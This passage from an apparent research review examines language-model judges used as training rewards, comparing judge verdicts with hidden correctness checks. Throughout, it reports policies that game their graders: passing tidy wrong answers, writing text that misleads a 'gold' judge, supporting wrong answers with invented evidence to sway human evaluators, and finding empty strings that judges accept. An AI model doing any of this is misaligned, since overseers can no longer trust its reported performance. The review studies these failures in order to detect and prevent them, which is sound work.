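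*Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found an even weaker connection between solving and judging. Eleven judges assessed answers by three weaker models, and were prompted to solve questions with a definite answer before judging them. After the researchers controlled for whether the assessed answer was right, the correlation between solving a question and judging it correctly was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of judge and dataset. The correlation would be much stronger if the judges were comparing each answer with their own.

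The judges tended to accept too many answers. On MMLU Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, the share they accepted was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that was correct.

### Judging by one's own answer

Lin and colleagues then had each judge answer the question in a separate step and gave it that answer, labeled as a reference answer, without mentioning that the judge had written it. The correlation between solving and judging rose by 0.35 on average and was above 0.5 in 22 of the 33 combinations.

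On MMLU Pro questions that the judges had answered correctly, the method raised their scores for spotting wrong answers from 0.46–0.75 to 0.78–0.97, where 1 is perfect. On questions they had answered wrongly, it made their judging worse, because they penalised right answers that contradicted their own mistakes. Overall, the method helped only judges that could answer more than about half of the questions, a threshold that Lin and colleagues expect to vary between datasets.

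Self-reference makes a judge behave more like the one in Chen and colleagues' model. The judge becomes less generous with wrong answers but more limited by its own competence. A developer who uses this method, or the related commit-first grading, as a training reward therefore lowers the risk of rewarding the policy for wrong answers but raises the risk that the judge's competence will limit what the policy can learn.

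### When the model is better than its judge

A judge's limits also matter when measuring a policy's true accuracy. A developer can pay experts to label the policy's answers, or have a judge grade many answers cheaply and correct for the judge's bias. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove a limit on how much using the judge can save.

The correction subtracts the judge's overestimate, measured on expert-labelled answers, from its acceptance rate. Suppose the judge accepts 80% of a policy's 100,000 answers. On 500 other answers from the same policy, the judge accepts 79%, but experts find only 71% correct. The judge overestimates accuracy by 8 points on this sample, so the corrected estimate of the policy's accuracy is 72%. Measuring the overestimate still requires expert labels, and a small sample gives only a rough value.

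The benefit of using a judge depends on r, the correlation between its verdicts and the true labels. Under the best possible correction, n true labels with a judge are equivalent to at most n/(1 − r²) without one. The theorem applies to a judge that agrees with the truth at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model is right. For such a judge, r² is at most 0.5, so it can at best halve the number of true labels needed, however many answers it grades.

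Suppose 900 of a model's 1,000 answers are right. A judge that accepts everything agrees with the truth 90% of the time but provides no information. A much better judge rejects all 100 wrong answers and 100 right ones. Half of its rejections are mistakes, so it also agrees with the truth 90% of the time, but its r² is 0.44, and each label used with it gives as much information as 1.8 labels without it.

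In tests on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, the saving stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. The saving was somewhat larger when the judge gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts, but it still stayed below a factor of two when the evaluated model was stronger.

The theorem limits how useful a judge is for measuring a policy, but not for training one. The better judge in the example accepts 89% of right answers and no wrong ones, so a policy could learn a great deal from it. But once the policy is better than its judge, a hidden check still needs at least half as many expert labels as it would without the judge.

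Another result in the paper is more relevant to training. Suppose every question has two possible answers, the judge's own answers serve as the key, and several models are right wherever the judge is right. Dorner and colleagues prove that the judge then ranks these models in reverse order of accuracy. When a model correctly answers a question the judge got wrong, it disagrees with the key and loses a point, so the most accurate model gets the lowest score.

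### Is checking easier than solving?

For some tasks, a judge can check an answer without solving the question. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of Sudoku, which takes many attempts to solve but little effort to check. But checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and checking every claim in an essay can take longer than writing it.

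*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that checking reasoning is easier than producing it. To solve a problem, a model must find a chain of deductions from the premises to the conclusion, whereas a checker only has to confirm that each step is valid. This argument requires that the solution spell out its steps and that the judge be able to recognise an invalid step.

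In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges can grade answers to questions they cannot solve. Experts marked 1,860 steps in 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for recent olympiad-level problems. When these models checked their own solutions, the share of steps they judged correctly was usually higher than the share they had got right. Pandit and colleagues conclude that checking tends to be easier than solving.

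The comparison shows only that the models checked better than a judge that approves every step. Such a judge is correct on exactly the steps that are right, so its score equals the share of steps the model got right.

Many other judges could barely tell right steps from wrong ones. The reported scores imply that Llama-3.3-70B accepted about 98% of right steps and caught only about 10% of wrong ones. GPT-5 did much better, averaging 87% across right and wrong steps. Judges that were better at solving hard problems generally ranked higher, and Pandit and colleagues suggest that checking may require a minimum of solving ability. More reasoning also helped, but a majority vote over many quick verdicts did not. Even a fairly strong judge accepted a step that claimed a general result after proving it for only one input.

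How much easier it is to check an answer than to produce one also depends on the kind of question. *The Future of Facts* (2026) divides the gap between producing and checking into factual, computational and aesthetic kinds. A judge may be able to check a computed result step by step, but a bare answer to a factual question, such as the name of a city, has no steps to check, so a judge without evidence has to know the fact.

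### Where a judge can grade beyond its competence

Chen and colleagues limit their model to questions with a single right answer, graded without a rubric or outside evidence. They acknowledge that the model underestimates a judge that can use an easy local check, such as whether the units agree or whether a formula holds in a simple special case. In the bottle problem, for example, a judge can go through the eight possible cases and confirm that the halving plan always succeeds in three tests.

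Confirming that a plan works is easier than confirming that no better plan exists. The judge needs the counting argument to know that two tests can never be enough. But it can reward an improvement over the reference just by checking that the plan works and that three is less than seven. Wei describes a similar case, the search for the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven unit hexagons. Anyone can check whether a proposed arrangement fits and measure its size without knowing the best one.

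A developer can also construct questions so that the answers are easy to check. *RLVE* (2025), which trains models on automatically generated problems, differentiates a function and has the model integrate the result. The program can then check the answer against the original function without integrating anything itself.

A judge that is given evidence can grade an answer without being able to solve the question. Kumar and colleagues tested a small model that can only decide whether a statement follows from a text. When they gave it the source and had it match each claim to the evidence, it found 92.7% of the errors and a language-model judge found 91.5%. The small model also raised a quarter fewer false alarms. It failed on summaries that paraphrase their source, where its balanced accuracy was 0.522, barely above guessing.

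Machine-checked proofs are the most extreme form of local checking. A proof checker such as Lean confirms each small step of a proof written in a formal language, and it can verify theorems it could never have proved itself. TPTP's *Trusting the Verifier*, a set of notes on checking the output of automated theorem provers, recommends relying on a weak system that handles only small steps, because it is easier to trust. The checker doesn't establish that the formal statement matches the original question, so someone has to check that separately.

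Research plans rarely allow checks of this kind. Wei gives the example of a new diet, which takes a moment to propose and years to test. A judge may notice that a study plan lacks a control group or that its budget doesn't add up, but it can't tell from the plan whether the diet would work.

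## What does a model learn when its judge has no reference?

Training a policy changes the mix of answers its judge grades, so the judge's error rates on a fixed set of answers can soon be out of date. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained models on their own reference-free verdicts and used a hidden check to see whether their answers improved.

### Training a model on its own verdicts

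The main experiment used GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model that served as both policy and judge. In each round, the policy wrote four answers to each of 128 questions. The judge received the question, the final answer and the brief working, then scored each answer from 0 to 1 and accepted those with a score of at least 0.5. Zhou then paired accepted answers with rejected answers to the same question and trained the policy with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely and the other less likely. Zhou calls the loop self-play because the same model writes and grades the answers.

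The policy had to answer in a fixed format with its reasoning mode turned off, which kept its accuracy at about 20%. Zhou chose this setting to study a policy that makes many mistakes.

The hidden check compared the policy's final answers with the correct ones on 1,319 test questions. Averaged over three runs, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while true accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. A developer who saw only the judge's verdicts would have thought the policy was nearly always right, when about four out of five of its answers were wrong.

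On a subset of 128 questions, Zhou had the original, unchanged judge grade wrong answers from before and after training. Its false accept rate rose from 65% to 89%. With the larger Qwen3-8B as both policy and judge, the rate rose from 44% to 93%, although that judge had been the strictest before training. The number of wrong answers hardly changed, so the policy had learned to make mistakes that the judge was more likely to miss. The wrong answers that passed after training were tidy solutions with faulty arithmetic, and they were shorter on average than those that passed before, so padding doesn't explain the increase.

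In a control experiment, Zhou kept the data and the algorithm (DPO) but rewarded exact matches with the correct answer instead of the judge's verdict. The judge–truth gap moved by less than 1 percentage point, and accuracy rose by about 3 points. When the verdict was the reward, acceptance rose by 14 points while accuracy stayed flat. The inflation therefore came from the judge's verdicts, not from DPO.

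The control also shows that the policy could learn little in this setting. Even perfect grading added only 3 points, probably because a model that can't reason at length has few ways to get better at arithmetic. Exploiting the judge's errors was almost the only way the policy could gain much reward.

Zhou repeated the experiment with Google's Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge. Three of five runs showed reward hacking, with acceptance rising by 16 to 21 points and no significant change in accuracy. Acceptance did not rise in the other two, although only the random seed differed. The hacking also took a different form than in the Qwen models, because answers in the three affected runs grew longer.

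### How large the gap can become

As explained earlier, the judge–truth gap depends on the policy's accuracy a and the judge's false accept and false reject rates:

gap = (1 − a)FAR − a·FRR.

Before training, Qwen3-4B had an accuracy of 0.209 and a false accept rate of 0.651, and Zhou's figures imply a false reject rate of 0.036. The gap between the share of answers the judge accepted and the share that were correct was therefore 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036, or about 0.51. In one of the three runs, training raised the false accept rate to 0.906 and the gap to about 0.72. The gap averaged 0.735 over the three runs. About two thirds of the final gap existed before training because the judge was already accepting most wrong answers.

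The gap is largest when the judge accepts every answer (FAR = 1, FRR = 0). It then equals 1 − a, the share of answers that are wrong. This limit holds for every judge, since no acceptance rate can exceed 100%. Zhou calls it falsifiable, but that is true only if a is the accuracy from before training and training is assumed not to lower it. Self-play came close to the limit in some settings but not in others, which is more informative.

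| Setting | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning off | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning step by step | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 |
| Qwen3-4B on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 |

When the policy could reason step by step, the gap stayed below 0.09, but only because there were few wrong answers to accept. After self-play, the judge accepted 54% of them. A judge can therefore show a small gap and still fail on harder questions. On TruthfulQA, the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than were right, and Zhou found no reward hacking.

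The judge's initial strictness also matters. Llama-3.1-8B accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers at the start, and self-play inflated its verdicts less. Zhou proposes calculating a risk score before training by multiplying the false accept rate by the share of wrong answers. By the formula above, this score equals the initial gap plus a·FRR, so developers can estimate most of the risk by auditing a small sample of answers.

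The wording of the judge's prompt can change the gap as much as training does. Zhou had several judges select among programs written by a small model, and used unit tests as the hidden check. With a strict prompt, Llama-3.1-8B accepted too few of the programs it chose, for a gap of −0.11. A milder prompt gave a gap of +0.72 on the same programs and tests. Llama was poor at telling working programs from broken ones with either prompt.

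Zhou's largest model has 14 billion parameters, and nearly all the self-play experiments used grade-school mathematics, so the results don't show how a much stronger judge would perform.

### Other judges accept the same mistakes

A policy might exploit a quirk of the judge it trains against, which grading by a different judge would reveal. Zhou tested this by having other models grade the answers that Qwen3-4B gave before and after self-play. The table shows the share of wrong answers each judge accepted and its J, the difference between its acceptance rates for right and wrong answers.

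| Judge | Wrong answers accepted: before / after | J: before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, used in training | 65% / 91% | 0.31 / 0.06 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% / 83% | 0.36 / 0.10 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% / 77% | 0.38 / 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% / 57% | 0.27 / 0.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% / 92% | 0.21 / 0.05 |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma | 44% / 55% | 0.31 / 0.09 |

Every judge became easier to mislead, although the policy had trained against only one of them. Llama's false accept rate rose least, but Llama also rejected more correct answers, so its J fell almost as far as the others'.

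The panel accepted an answer only if all three members did, which is the strictest way to combine their verdicts. It still passed 55% of the wrong answers in this run and 65% on average over three runs. It also rejected more than a third of the right answers.

Zhou attributes this to a blind spot that the judges share. Their errors were correlated, but each judge's own weakness explains more of the final result. If the three had erred independently, the panel would have accepted 47% of the wrong answers after training (0.906 × 0.568 × 0.918), not much below the actual 55%. Before training, the same calculation gives 24%, while the panel accepted 44%. Shared mistakes therefore hurt the panel more before training. Afterwards, two of the three judges each accepted over 90% of the wrong answers, so shared mistakes could add little.

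Zhou trained the policy to produce answers that all three judges on the panel accepted, but true accuracy did not change. On the smaller set of audit questions, the panel's false accept rate rose from 41% to 73%. The false accept rate of Qwen3-14B, which had no part in the reward, rose from 56% to 85%.

Adding judges may fail. Suppose each judge is more likely to accept a wrong answer the more plausible it looks, and the judges agree on what looks plausible. A wrong answer that looks plausible enough will then pass every judge, and also any voting rule under which an extra vote in favour never hurts. A panel can avoid this only if at least one judge rejects answers for some other reason, such as having worked out the solution.

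### Making the judge answer first

Zhou blames anchoring, the influence a text has on a judge that has seen it. The judge's standard prompt already included an instruction to solve the problem independently. A stronger prompt required the judge to solve the problem before scoring and to reject the answer if unsure, but it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers the policy gave after self-play.

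In commit-first grading, the judge must write down its own final answer before comparing it with the policy's, and it accepts only if the two match. This cut the false accept rate from 71.9% to 1.2%, even though the judge could see the policy's answer throughout. The judge's own answer was right 97% of the time. Hiding the policy's answer until the judge had solved the problem worked about as well. On the full test set, the judge then accepted 97% of right answers and about 1% of wrong ones.

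A judge that reaches its answer independently, like the private solver in Chen and colleagues' model, accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. Its false accept rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate on the questions the policy got wrong, which was 7% here. The judge's false accept rate was well below that limit with commit-first grading, but ten times the limit with the stronger prompt. Under that prompt, the judge therefore cannot have been following the instruction to solve the problems independently and compare answers.

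Anchoring may not be the whole explanation. The ordinary judge could write at most 256 tokens, and its output format put the score before the explanation, so it may have had little chance to work anything out before giving a verdict. In the Gemma experiment, the judge that solved problems without seeing the answer had its reasoning mode on and could use 2,048 tokens. Answering first may help partly because the judge then does the calculation.

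Zhou also used the safer method as the reward, hiding the policy's answer while the judge solved the problem. Across three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The method prevented reward hacking, but the policy's accuracy at mathematics stayed flat, though a developer would have known this.

These results come from a favourable case, in which the judge could solve 93% of the problems and the policy, with its reasoning turned off, could solve about 20%. A policy more capable than its judge would do worse, because the judge would reject correct answers that it could not have produced.

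In Zhou's programming experiment, Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems, and a judge picked the one it rated best. When Qwen3-1.7B, a weak judge, chose among its own programs, the gap grew from 0.20 with one program to 0.59 with 16, but the share of chosen programs that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%. Choosing among many programs had an effect like that of training, even though the model didn't change. Making the judge commit to its own solution first reduced the gap from 0.38 to 0.23 for Qwen3-8B, but increased it to 0.64 for Qwen3-1.7B because most of that judge's own solutions were wrong.

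Commit-first grading also works only when two solvers can be expected to reach the same final answer. Two good research plans may have little in common, so a judge that wrote its own plan and required a match would be grading strictly again, with itself as the expert. Zhou suggests that a judge could commit to a rubric or a set of tests instead, but has not tried it.

### Open-ended tasks and a deceived "gold" judge

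When a task has no single right answer, researchers also lack a simple hidden check. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a stronger model as the check. This "gold" judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, which scored answers to a wide range of instructions on a scale from 0 to 9, without a reference. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores, then used those models as the judges in training.

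Some of the small judges gave a score immediately, while others were trained on the gold judge's written reasoning and reasoned before scoring. On a fixed set of answers, the two kinds agreed with the gold judge about equally well. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.88 for a 14-billion-parameter judge that did not reason, and 0.86 and 0.89 for reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters, respectively.

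Policies trained against the judges without reasoning came to earn almost the maximum reward, but their scores from the gold judge eventually fell. Larger judges delayed this but did not prevent it. Policies trained against the reasoning judges kept improving on the gold judge's scores as well, which would have looked like success to a researcher who treated the gold judge as the truth.

Liu and colleagues then read the outputs. The policy based on Llama-3.1-8B had learned to avoid the task and write text that misled the judge into giving it high marks, which it did in all 100 examples they inspected. The researchers rewrote the gold judge's prompt several times to counter this behaviour, but the judge still failed to detect it.

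The same strategy also deceived a different judge on a different set of questions. Arena-Hard-V2 is a widely used benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. On its creative-writing questions, the Llama policy won about 90% of the comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash and ranked above the far more capable Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini. It won only 39% on the benchmark's hard prompts. A second Llama policy, trained against a judge that compares two answers at a time, scored 91% on creative writing and 86% on the hard prompts. Policies based on two Qwen models did not score this high, so the starting model matters too.

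Small judges that reasoned for about 1,000 tokens led to higher scores from the gold judge than those that used about 40. Reasoning judges that had not learned from the gold judge's reasoning did no better than judges without reasoning. Liu and colleagues conclude that access to this reasoning is essential. A more worrying interpretation is that a close copy of the gold judge also copies its weaknesses, so the same outputs deceive both.

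The gold scores rose slowly until between 700 and 1,000 training steps, then rose quickly. A shorter experiment could have missed the deceptive strategy. In Zhou's experiments a program could expose the inflated verdicts, but here people had to read the answers to find them.

Human evaluators can be misled too. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on automatic rewards designed to imitate human approval. They gave evaluators three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, or ten to judge a program. After training, approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but correctness barely improved. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by 24 points for the passages and 18 for the programs. Some of the models had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence.

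### When self-reward raised true accuracy

Training on reference-free verdicts has also produced real gains. Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, had Qwen2.5-7B play Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A fixed copy of the same model judged the solutions, and a program checked them separately. The judge saw only the final expression, so the policy's explanations could not affect the verdict.

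The outcome depended on the judge's prompt. With three of four prompts, the policy learned to produce wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and the judge's verdicts became less accurate. With the fourth and most explicit prompt, the policy improved by about 20%, as much as it did when the program supplied the reward. Simonds and colleagues had refined that prompt to reduce false accepts, which they could do because they had the program. A developer without a hidden check like this would not know which of the four prompts to trust.

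Simonds and colleagues then turned to integrals from the qualifying exam of the MIT Integration Bee, a university competition. The model generated its own practice problems, judged its own solutions, and reached 43% on the exam, an 8% improvement. Progress then stopped, and they think this was because the judge had not improved along with the policy.

In one experiment, the judge was weaker than the policy. GPT-4o, which solves 42% of the exam's problems, judged a version of Qwen that started at 50%. The policy reached 67% and was still improving when training stopped. This is evidence that training with a judge can raise a policy above the judge's own competence, at least when answers are as easy to check as integrals are. But the exam has only 20 problems, so the 17-point gain amounts to three or four of them.

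Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, ran a better-controlled test, training Qwen3-1.7B on competition mathematics and changing only the reward. The judge, a model with about 26 billion parameters, returned the probability that an answer was correct. They had calibrated it on 1,024 labelled answers by other models, adjusting its probabilities to match how often such answers were right. The judge saw no reference answers during Qwen's training.

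| Reward | Accuracy on 500 test problems |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Ordinary judge of similar size | 75.5% |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

Training with the calibrated judge improved the policy as much as training with the answer key. Random rewards added almost nothing, so the gain came from the judge's verdicts rather than from training itself. The ordinary judge did nearly as well, and the difference between the two judges is within the margin of error. The average reward stayed 4 to 6 points below the true accuracy throughout, and the gap did not grow.

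Unlike in Zhou's main experiment, the policy could reason at length and was usually right on the test problems, and the judge was about fifteen times larger than the policy. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on problems that the policy mostly failed, accuracy on the test set rose to 74.1% with the judge and 75.3% with the answer key. The judge had become overconfident on these problems, with an average estimate of 28% when only 17% of the answers were right. But the share of wrong answers it accepted stayed at 9–10%, so the policy had not learned to exploit it. These results come from a single run for each reward, and the company that made the judge also ran the study.

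Proofs are a harder test, because no program can check one written in ordinary language. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a judge to find flaws in proofs without a reference solution, then used its scores to reward a model that writes proofs. They rewarded the judge for matching the scores experts had given a set of proofs. It could still match a low score by inventing a flaw, so they trained another model to check whether the flaws it named were real.

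They also retrained the judge as the policy improved. The judge produced many separate analyses of each new proof, and the checking model confirmed or dismissed each reported flaw. The results became training data for the next version of the judge, and in the last two rounds they replaced human labels entirely. The final model fully solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians checked the proofs, so these results don't depend on the judge's own verdicts.

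This is the strongest evidence for reference-free training, but the method relied on much more than a prompt. The experts' scores gave the judge an external standard, and retraining kept it from falling behind the policy. At the competitions the model also generated and checked many proofs per problem, so training explains only part of its results. The paper does not compare the model with a policy trained on reference solutions.

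### Rewards with no outside labels

Some methods use no expert labels and instead reward a policy for agreeing with itself. With a majority-vote reward, the policy answers a question many times and is rewarded for the answers that match the most common one. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that rewarding self-agreement or confidence first raises accuracy and then lowers it. They argue that such rewards strengthen whatever the model already prefers, which helps only where its confidence matches its correctness. Having the model verify solutions to problems that are easier to check than to solve gave steadier gains in their preliminary tests.

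*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports similar failures. For a small general model on science questions, the majority-vote reward rose sharply while performance fell. Only a mathematics-specialised model stayed stable with this reward, and only on mathematics.

Surprisingly, majority votes work even though the most common answer is often wrong. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain this by looking at a whole batch of questions. Each question pushes the policy's parameters in some direction, and training adds up the pushes. If the wrong votes push in unrelated directions, they largely cancel out, while the right ones reinforce each other.

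They tested this by corrupting correct labels and measuring the cosine between the resulting update and the one from the correct labels. The cosine is 1 if the two updates point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. Flipping 20% of the labels at random left the cosine at about 1. Flipping the same share by a rule that penalised long right answers and rewarded short wrong ones reduced it to 0.29. With 31% flipped by that rule, it was −0.13, so the update pointed slightly away from the correct one.

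This helps to reconcile the successes with Zhou's results. A judge that misses scattered errors does less harm than one that accepts any tidy-looking solution, because the second repeats the same mistake across questions. Wilson and colleagues' measurements suggest that the harm may start small. A learned reward model that favoured certain kinds of answer on every question still had a cosine of 0.98 at the start of training. That figure describes a single update, before the policy has had time to produce more of the answers the reward model favours.

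Even in Wilson and colleagues' experiments, the majority vote did not fully replace the answer key. After 20 training steps, the accuracy of a single answer had risen by 24 points with the vote and 26 with the key. The accuracy of the most common of 64 answers rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with the vote and to 84.5% with the key. Training on the vote mainly made the policy give its usual answer more consistently.

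Another option is to train the judge along with the policy. In *CoVerRL* (2026), one model learns both roles without labels, and its rewards stayed more than 90% accurate. But *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) warns that if the two roles share parameters, training the policy can make the judge more likely to accept that policy's answers. The paper found that training the judge on labelled examples did not fully prevent this, and added a penalty for accepting answers that fail.

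Higher accuracy also doesn't mean that a policy can solve new kinds of problem. Agnihotri and Kapoor found 31 test problems that their policy had never solved in four attempts before training and solved at least once afterwards. The policy also lost 15 that it had solved before. The policy trained with the random reward gained 25 and lost 22, which means that much of this turnover was chance.

*Phantom Gains* (2026) tested more directly whether better grading would help a model solve such problems. The model was trained on its own answers, selected either by majority vote or by checking them against the correct answers. In each run, it learned to solve at most two of the problems it had rarely or never solved before, compared with 8 to 11 when it was trained on an outside teacher's solutions. Even checking against the correct answers did not close this gap, because a perfect grader can only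 choose among the answers the model produces.

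## Do references and rubrics prevent reward hacking?

References and rubrics change which errors a policy can exploit, but neither prevents reward hacking. In the self-play experiments, policies exploited judges that had no reference. A judge with a reference only has to compare two answers, so a wrong answer should fail, but judges given the correct answer can still reward responses with no content. Zhao, Liu and colleagues found this in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) after one of their training runs collapsed.

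### A more accurate judge that was easier to exploit

In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), Huang, Zeng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics with a two-stage grader. A program compared each answer with the reference, and a small language model rechecked the answers that the program rejected. The Qwen model averaged 57.3 on six mathematics benchmarks when the second stage used an ordinary language model, and 55.0 when the program graded alone.

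The researchers then fine-tuned the small model for grading. On a fixed set of answers, it recognised 62% of the right ones, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were right, up from 68%. But after about 450 steps of training against it, the policy's reward surged while its true accuracy fell, as estimated by GPT-4o, which also had the references. The policy had found meaningless strings that the fine-tuned judge accepted. Even the policy's best version averaged only 55.6.

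When Huang and colleagues tested the ordinary model directly with empty answers, it also accepted many of them, but the policy never exploited it. They suspect the policy wasn't strong enough to find the model's flaws. A developer therefore can't tell from a list of a judge's flaws which ones a policy will exploit.

### Which flaw a policy finds first

A flaw matters in training only if the policy produces answers that trigger it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, therefore combine two rates that a developer can measure before training. One is the share p of the policy's answers that follow a given pattern, and the other is the judge's false accept rate for that pattern. Their product is the pattern's exposure. Multiplied by the number of answers per training step, here 256, it gives the expected number of undeserved rewards per step:

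expected undeserved rewards per step = 256 × p × FAR.

In one run, the policy produced one pattern in 2.13% of its answers, and the judge accepted it 61% of the time, giving an expected reward count of about 3.3 per step. It produced another pattern in 0.59% of its answers, and the judge accepted that one 90% of the time, giving about 1.4 per step. The policy exploited the first pattern, although an audit of the judge alone would have suggested the second.

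Lyu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems with whole-number answers, using seven judges that all had the reference. They studied 14 known patterns of empty answers. On its own, the policy produced these only 19 times in 174,760 responses, so before reinforcement learning the researchers fine-tuned it on its own correct answers, with about a quarter replaced by the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and they rotated these shares across three starting policies. This made the same pattern common in one policy and rare in another, while each judge's false accept rate for it stayed the same.

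The policy exploited at least one pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs, and it always started with the pattern that had the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest false accept rate in only 6 of those 12 runs and was the policy's most frequent pattern in only 2. In 5 runs it was neither, so predicting which pattern the policy will exploit first requires both the false accept rate and the frequency.

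Six further runs used only two planted patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. The researchers chose each pair so that exposure predicted one pattern and one of the two rates alone predicted the other. They recorded their predictions before training, and the predictions based on exposure were correct in all six runs.

They also repeated four runs, using a rule to block one pattern in each. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploited pattern in three of the four. In two, the rule blocked the pattern that the policy had originally exploited first. This delayed exploitation by only 10 and 20 steps, because the policy turned to another pattern. Patching flaws one at a time may therefore help developers little.

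Exposure also explains the puzzle left by Huang and colleagues, whose two judges were among the seven. On the policy's ordinary answers, the fine-tuned judge had a balanced accuracy of 97.9%, compared with 93.3% for the original model. But on two of the planted patterns, the fine-tuned judge had false accept rates of 63% and 61%, compared with 13% and 37% for the original. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one. Ordinary answers rarely contain these patterns, so accuracy on them is a poor guide to how a judge will handle the patterns.

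### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

All 12 cases of exploitation occurred among the 21 runs that combined planted patterns with hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. None of the 12 runs on easier problems led to exploitation. The judges accepted the patterns equally often on both sets, but the sets differed in how much GRPO rewards an accepted answer.

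If the judge accepts a share q of a group of eight answers, each accepted answer has the advantage

√(7(1 − q) / (8q)).

The factor 7/8 comes from estimating the standard deviation from a sample of eight. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 19–23% of answers to hard problems, which gives an accepted answer an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. They accepted 61–67% on easier problems, which lowers the advantage to 0.7 to 0.8. An accepted empty answer therefore pushes the policy about 2.6 times as strongly on a hard problem, where it may be the only answer in its group to earn a reward.

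A pattern also spreads only if it passes more often than the policy's average answer. One that passes half the time therefore becomes rarer on easier problems but more common on hard ones. Once it makes up most of the answers, only a pattern that the judge accepts even more often can replace it, and this happened in several runs. So exposure before training predicts the first pattern a policy exploits, but not necessarily the last.

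The study doesn't show how often policies find such patterns on their own. Three control runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation in 300 steps. Huang and colleagues' policy found patterns that nobody had planted, but it was larger and trained for longer. The main results also come from only one small policy and three fine-tuned starting points.

### When the judge credits unmet criteria

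Policies can also exploit judges that grade with a rubric. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the same answers with the same rubrics, but its grades did not affect the reward.

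Every 25 steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the training judge now credited but had not at the previous check. They measured the share of these new credits, weighted by importance, that all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Questions | Agreement with panel before training | New credits that the whole panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
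| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

These percentages probably exaggerate how much of what the policy learned was exploitation. A judge's random errors vary between checks, so some wrong credits look new even if the policy hasn't changed. As real improvement slows, these errors make up more of the new credits. HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, provides better evidence. The score of the policy trained with the weak judge rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then slipped to 27.7% by step 450, while its training reward kept rising. The policy trained with the strong judge scored 31.6% at step 450.

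The weak judge gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one, but both made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, credited claims that an answer merely implied, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak judge in much the same way.

The panel can also be wrong. In a separate test against medical experts' verdicts, its members scored 80 to 81, the strong judge 80 and the weak judge 76, where 100 is perfect agreement. The two judges were only four points apart, yet training runs with them went very differently, probably because the policy learned to exploit the weak judge's errors.

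Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that requires no second judge. They had the policy answer with the rubric in its prompt, then measured the probability the policy assigned to those answers without the rubric. With the weak judge, this measure peaked in mid-training and then levelled off or fell. It peaked within 100 steps of the panel's scores, while the training judge's scores kept rising almost to the end.

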